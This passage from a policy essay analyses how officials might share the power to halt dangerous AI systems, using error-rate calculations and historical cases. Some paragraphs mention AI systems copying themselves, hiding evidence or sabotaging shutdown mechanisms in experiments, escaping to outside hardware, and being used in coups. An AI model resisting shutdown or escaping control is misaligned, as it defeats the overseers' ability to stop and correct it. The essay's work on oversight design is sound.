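The left side is the harm that the second official avoids by preventing wrongful halts. The right side is the harm that the official causes by blocking some justified halts and delaying the rest.

If one alarm in ten is real and delay does no harm, two signatures are better than one only when *M* is less than 4.75 times *W*. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the limit rises to about 52 times *W*. A second signature therefore suits a power for which many alarms are false.

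Suppose an AI model earns $20 million a day and a wrongful halt lasts 18 days, as long as the one in June 2026, losing $360 million in revenue. If one alarm in ten is real, two signatures would be better for emergencies that cost less than about $1.7 billion, and one signature would be better for larger ones. The AI Kill Switch Act covers incidents that cause $100 million of damage, well under that limit. But lost revenue is only a rough guide to *W*, since some users lose more than they were paying and others can switch to another model.

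Even a small cost of delay can change the answer. With these error rates, both officials agree in 81 percent of real emergencies, and waiting for the second signature does harm in all of those. The second official blocks the halt in only another 9 percent. If waiting is a tenth as bad as missing the emergency, the limit on *M* falls from 4.75 to 2.5 times *W*. If waiting is as bad as never halting, the limit falls to less than half of *W*.

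In *The Calculus of Consent*, a book on how groups should choose their voting rules, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) similarly distinguish the costs that other people's decisions impose on someone from the costs of taking part in deciding. They write in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the second kind counted. They qualify this because a lone decision-maker can impose large costs on everyone else.

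The formula supports their point. If delay does no harm, relying on a single official is never the best choice. It is better to require both signatures below the limit of 4.75 and to let either official halt alone above it. A single official is best only when wrongful halts are the bigger worry but waiting for a second signature would do more harm than it prevents.

### How realistic are the numbers?

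The best available evidence on missed halts comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 reports in a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical means to stop the system for vehicles, robots and AI agents.

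These figures do not give a value for *m*, because in many cases nobody had the power to stop the system. The database records harms, so it also contains little evidence about officials who halt harmless systems. Still, it suggests that too few halts have been a more common problem so far than too many.

People who have the authority to stop often do not use it. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Many of those landings presumably end safely, so the figure is not directly comparable to AI emergencies, but it suggests that a 10 percent miss rate is optimistic. If each official missed half of all emergencies, two signatures would miss 75 percent, and the limit on *M* would fall to 1.7 times *W*.

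Letting anyone halt a system doesn't guarantee that someone will. In February 2026 a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Any of the riders who passed him could have pressed the stop button, but none did for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. The calculation for officials who can each halt alone implies that this should almost never happen, but it assumes that people decide separately, and bystanders can leave the job to each other. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

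Two signatories might each become careless, expecting the other to catch mistakes. But each would have to wrongly sign more than 22 percent of the time, up from 5 percent, before the pair ordered more wrongful halts than one careful official.

The harm from delaying a halt probably varies from case to case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward while they are confined to data centers. It is much harder once copies are running on consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers. A few hours' delay might therefore do almost no harm, or as much harm as never halting, depending on whether the system escapes in the meantime. In March 2020, the Fed waited at most about two days for Mnuchin's first approval, which would be far too long if an AI system could escape in that time.

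In other emergencies, the slow step is finding out what to halt. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose security team stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later. Until then, a government official could not have known which company to order to stop, so requiring a second signature would have added little delay.

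A halt may also fail to stop all of the harm. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms often control them, and stopping one can leave the others running. A halt doesn't undo payments already made or messages already sent. If a halt would prevent only half the harm, failing to order it does half as much damage as missing a fully effective one, which strengthens the case for a second signature. But the officials' order depends on several firms carrying it out, so people other than the two signers can already delay the halt.

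The harm from a wrongful halt depends partly on how crude the order is. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls, and no proportionate remedies. In June the result was a worldwide outage. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the outage hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks. An order limited to the flawed feature would have done less harm, and the less harm a mistaken halt does, the weaker the case for a second signature.

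### Officials who are not making honest mistakes

The formula treats errors as accidents. Officials may also refuse a halt, or order one, for their own purposes.

A second official whose signature is required can demand concessions in return for signing, and the first official will concede more in a worse emergency. A company that wants to block a halt needs to persuade only one of the two to refuse. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each official, it could block a halt 36 percent of the time. If either official could order a halt alone, the company would have to persuade both, and its chance would be 4 percent.

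The opposite danger is an official who orders a halt to gain power. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a country. One of their main worries is that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several parties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

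Halt orders could undo that protection. An official who stopped every leading AI company except one would leave that company, and whoever controls it, without rivals. The harm would go far beyond lost revenue, and the official would control how likely a wrongful order was. The June order applied to one company while its competitors carried on. Anthropic argued at the time that other public models had comparable abilities. That does not mean the order was meant to favor anyone, but a halt that spares equally capable rivals deserves a closer look before anyone confirms it.

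A second signature helps against this kind of abuse only if the second official is free to refuse. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to stage such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A President who wanted to halt a rival's AI could tell two cabinet members to sign as easily as one. If the President's own side were misusing an AI system, requiring a cabinet member's signature would let the President block the halt needed to stop the misuse. The Treasury Secretary's signature has much the same weakness when the President wants to withhold a loan.

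A second signature works better against an ambitious official below the President. A Commerce Secretary who acted without the President's knowledge, or who took a company's side against its competitor, would have to convince a colleague with no stake in the matter.

### Why a halt is not a loan

The main argument for the Treasury's signature, that elected officials should control risks to public money, doesn't apply to an AI halt, because the losses from a halt fall mainly on the company and its users. A second signature on a halt has to be justified by the mistakes and abuses it would prevent.

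If the Treasury Secretary turns down a Fed facility, a market goes without government help, but if a second official turns down a halt, a possibly dangerous system keeps running. In both cases nothing changes unless both officials agree, but an AI system might use the time to copy itself, hide evidence or interfere with the means of stopping it. A bank in trouble may hide its losses, but a loan, unlike an AI system, cannot act on its own to resist a decision. Perez describes experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though he notes that such tests are artificial and don't show how often this would happen in the real world.

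Wrongful halts and missed halts also harm different people. A wrongly halted company knows it at once and has the money and motive to go to court. The people a missed halt would harm may not know that anyone considered one. Later review is therefore more likely to correct a wrongful halt than a missed one, which is a reason to check a halt after it starts.

Review after the fact can come too late to prevent harm, though. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order, finding that the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. By then the industry had begun to suffer lasting effects. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

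Finally, a halt can do harm even when it is justified. In July 2013, firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire in Quebec shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the train's air brakes. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, which rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Halting an AI agent that runs part of a hospital or a power grid could pose a similar problem. Whoever orders a halt should ask someone who knows what depends on the system, but the person consulted doesn't need a veto.

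### Four ways to share the decision

Officials could share the power to halt in at least four ways. The last row adds deputies to a two-signature rule. In the table, a keyholder's silence counts as consent after a deadline.

| Design | Can one official overreach? | Delay before a halt | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign before any halt | No | Until the second signs | Whoever is less willing to halt |
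| One signs; the halt lapses unless a second confirms it within hours | Only until the deadline | None | The second official, once the halt has begun |
| Either may halt; both must agree to restart | Yes, for as long as they like | None | Whoever is less willing to restart |
| Both sign, with named deputies and a default | Only if the other keyholder and deputy are unreachable | No longer than the deadline | Less for anyone who stays silent |

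### Both sign before any halt

American law already requires something like a second signature to shut down a dangerous workplace. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do it. A judge is much more independent than a second cabinet member, because the President cannot fire federal judges.

Two signatures also protect against theft and fraud, because someone who wanted to halt a model fraudulently would need to steal or forge two approvals instead of one. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that making AI companies build an off switch creates a weakness that outsiders could exploit. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed to let authorized outsiders read messages, in which researchers found a serious flaw in 1994. Perez reports a smaller case, in which an AI agent shut itself down,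 deleted its files and handed over control to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

The drawback of this design is that one official who hesitates or cannot be found leaves the system running when a halt matters most. With the illustrative error rates, this happens in nearly a fifth of real emergencies, not counting delays. That makes it a poor rule for halting a system that is already attacking others. It makes more sense for blocking a release, as the Senate draft would, because a day's wait does little harm if the company keeps the model contained in the meantime.

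### Halt now, confirm within hours

The federal environmental regulator can similarly issue an emergency order on air pollution by itself, for up to 60 days, when going to court first would be impracticable. Perez proposes comparable orders for AI. Each would include the agency's reasons, lapse after a short period unless the agency renewed it on fresh evidence, and specify the conditions for restarting and who could certify that they had been met. His plan does not require a second authority to confirm the order, but the expiry date would be a natural time for one to do so.

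Suppose the second official has 24 hours to confirm a halt, and that a wrongful halt would otherwise last 18 days, with its cost building evenly over that time. The expected cost of wrongful halts for each false alarm is 5 percent of *W* with one signature, about 0.5 percent with confirmation after a day, and 0.25 percent with two signatures in advance. Confirmation therefore gives most of the protection of two advance signatures without delaying the halt. The real saving would be smaller, since the first hours of an unexpected outage are probably the most disruptive and a company may need time to restart.

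The June order is a useful test of this design. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. A second official would have had to decide by Saturday evening whether the flaw justified a halt. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and already known. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need fixing, and that finding one is not a national security crisis. Officials may have had a good answer to these objections, but the government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. The second official, facing a deadline, would at least have had a reason to ask for the evidence.

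One serious weakness of the rule is that the second official can end a justified halt by doing nothing, much as Mnuchin could end the Fed's facilities by letting them expire. If the second official is as likely as the first to miss an emergency, the system will be running after a day almost as often as if the halt had required both signatures from the start, though a day of investigation should make a mistake less likely. Congress could instead let the halt continue unless the second official refused in writing, but then nobody might ever review it.

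The other weakness is that the first official could sign a new order each time the old one lapsed. Something similar happened in 2010, when a judge blocked the drilling ban and the Interior Department replaced it with another to the same effect. The trial court held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the first ban. A rule for AI would need to forbid a second halt on the same evidence.

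### Either may halt, both must agree to restart

After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the plane. China acted on the 11th, Europe on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. If all three had needed to agree first, China would have waited two days. Each could act alone, but only over its own airlines and airspace, which limited the damage a mistaken regulator could do.

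The American order set no date for the planes to return. Each aircraft could fly again only after completing repairs the regulator had specified. Perez thinks AI law neglects such conditions for resuming after a halt. In June, access to Anthropic's models returned in stages after the company had trained a filter that blocked the flaw the government had pointed to, but no law had required that.

This design misses the fewest emergencies, about 1 percent in the illustration, because one alert official is enough to halt the system. It also produces the most wrongful halts, at 9.75 percent. If both officials then took a fresh look, they would wrongly refuse to restart in about a tenth of those cases. But the official who ordered the halt would probably defend it. A stop that many people can trigger will also attract abuse. One British train operator counted 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger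 alarms in a year.

I think the hardest objection to answer is that either official could keep a company shut indefinitely. The company would lose money every day and might agree to almost anything to restart, including changes unrelated to safety. The rule would also suit anyone who wanted to remove a rival AI from competition. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews a license. If both had to renew it, the hardware would enforce the same arrangement and be open to the same abuse.

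Congress could reduce the danger by having a court make the final decision, after a week or two, on whether to allow a restart. That would protect the company, but a judge with no technical staff might struggle to tell whether a repair had worked.

### Deputies and a default

The Fed's rules have no fallback for a Treasury Secretary who can't be reached, and that gap would matter more for an AI halt. When both officials must sign, having the second unreachable in one emergency out of ten would raise the share of missed halts from 19 to 27 percent. A deputy who can always be reached and judges as well as the second official would bring it back to 19 percent.

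The law could also treat silence as consent once a deadline has passed. Without a deputy, that would cut missed halts to about 18 percent and raise wrongful ones from about 0.2 to 0.7 percent. Railways adopted a similar default long ago. Staff put small explosives on the track to warn drivers, and an 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who set one off and then saw no further signal to treat that as a danger signal. On the same principle, jobs stop if OpenAI's new control system breaks.

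People could exploit a default of this kind. An official who wanted a halt could wait until the other keyholder was on a long flight. An attacker might cut off both the keyholder and the deputy. An AI rule could partly guard against this by requiring a record of every attempt to contact them. Each deputy also adds another set of credentials that someone could steal.

Deputies don't make the decision more independent, because they usually answer to the same superior as the official they replace. A third keyholder from another institution could do more. If any two of the three could order a halt, one keyholder's absence would not prevent it, and no keyholder could demand concessions in return for signing, because the other two could order the halt themselves.

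Finding three people who do not share a boss is difficult. A cabinet secretary could be one and a federal judge on emergency duty another. A member of a new AI commission might not qualify as the third, because the President could probably dismiss them too. A state official could qualify, but would bring other political loyalties.
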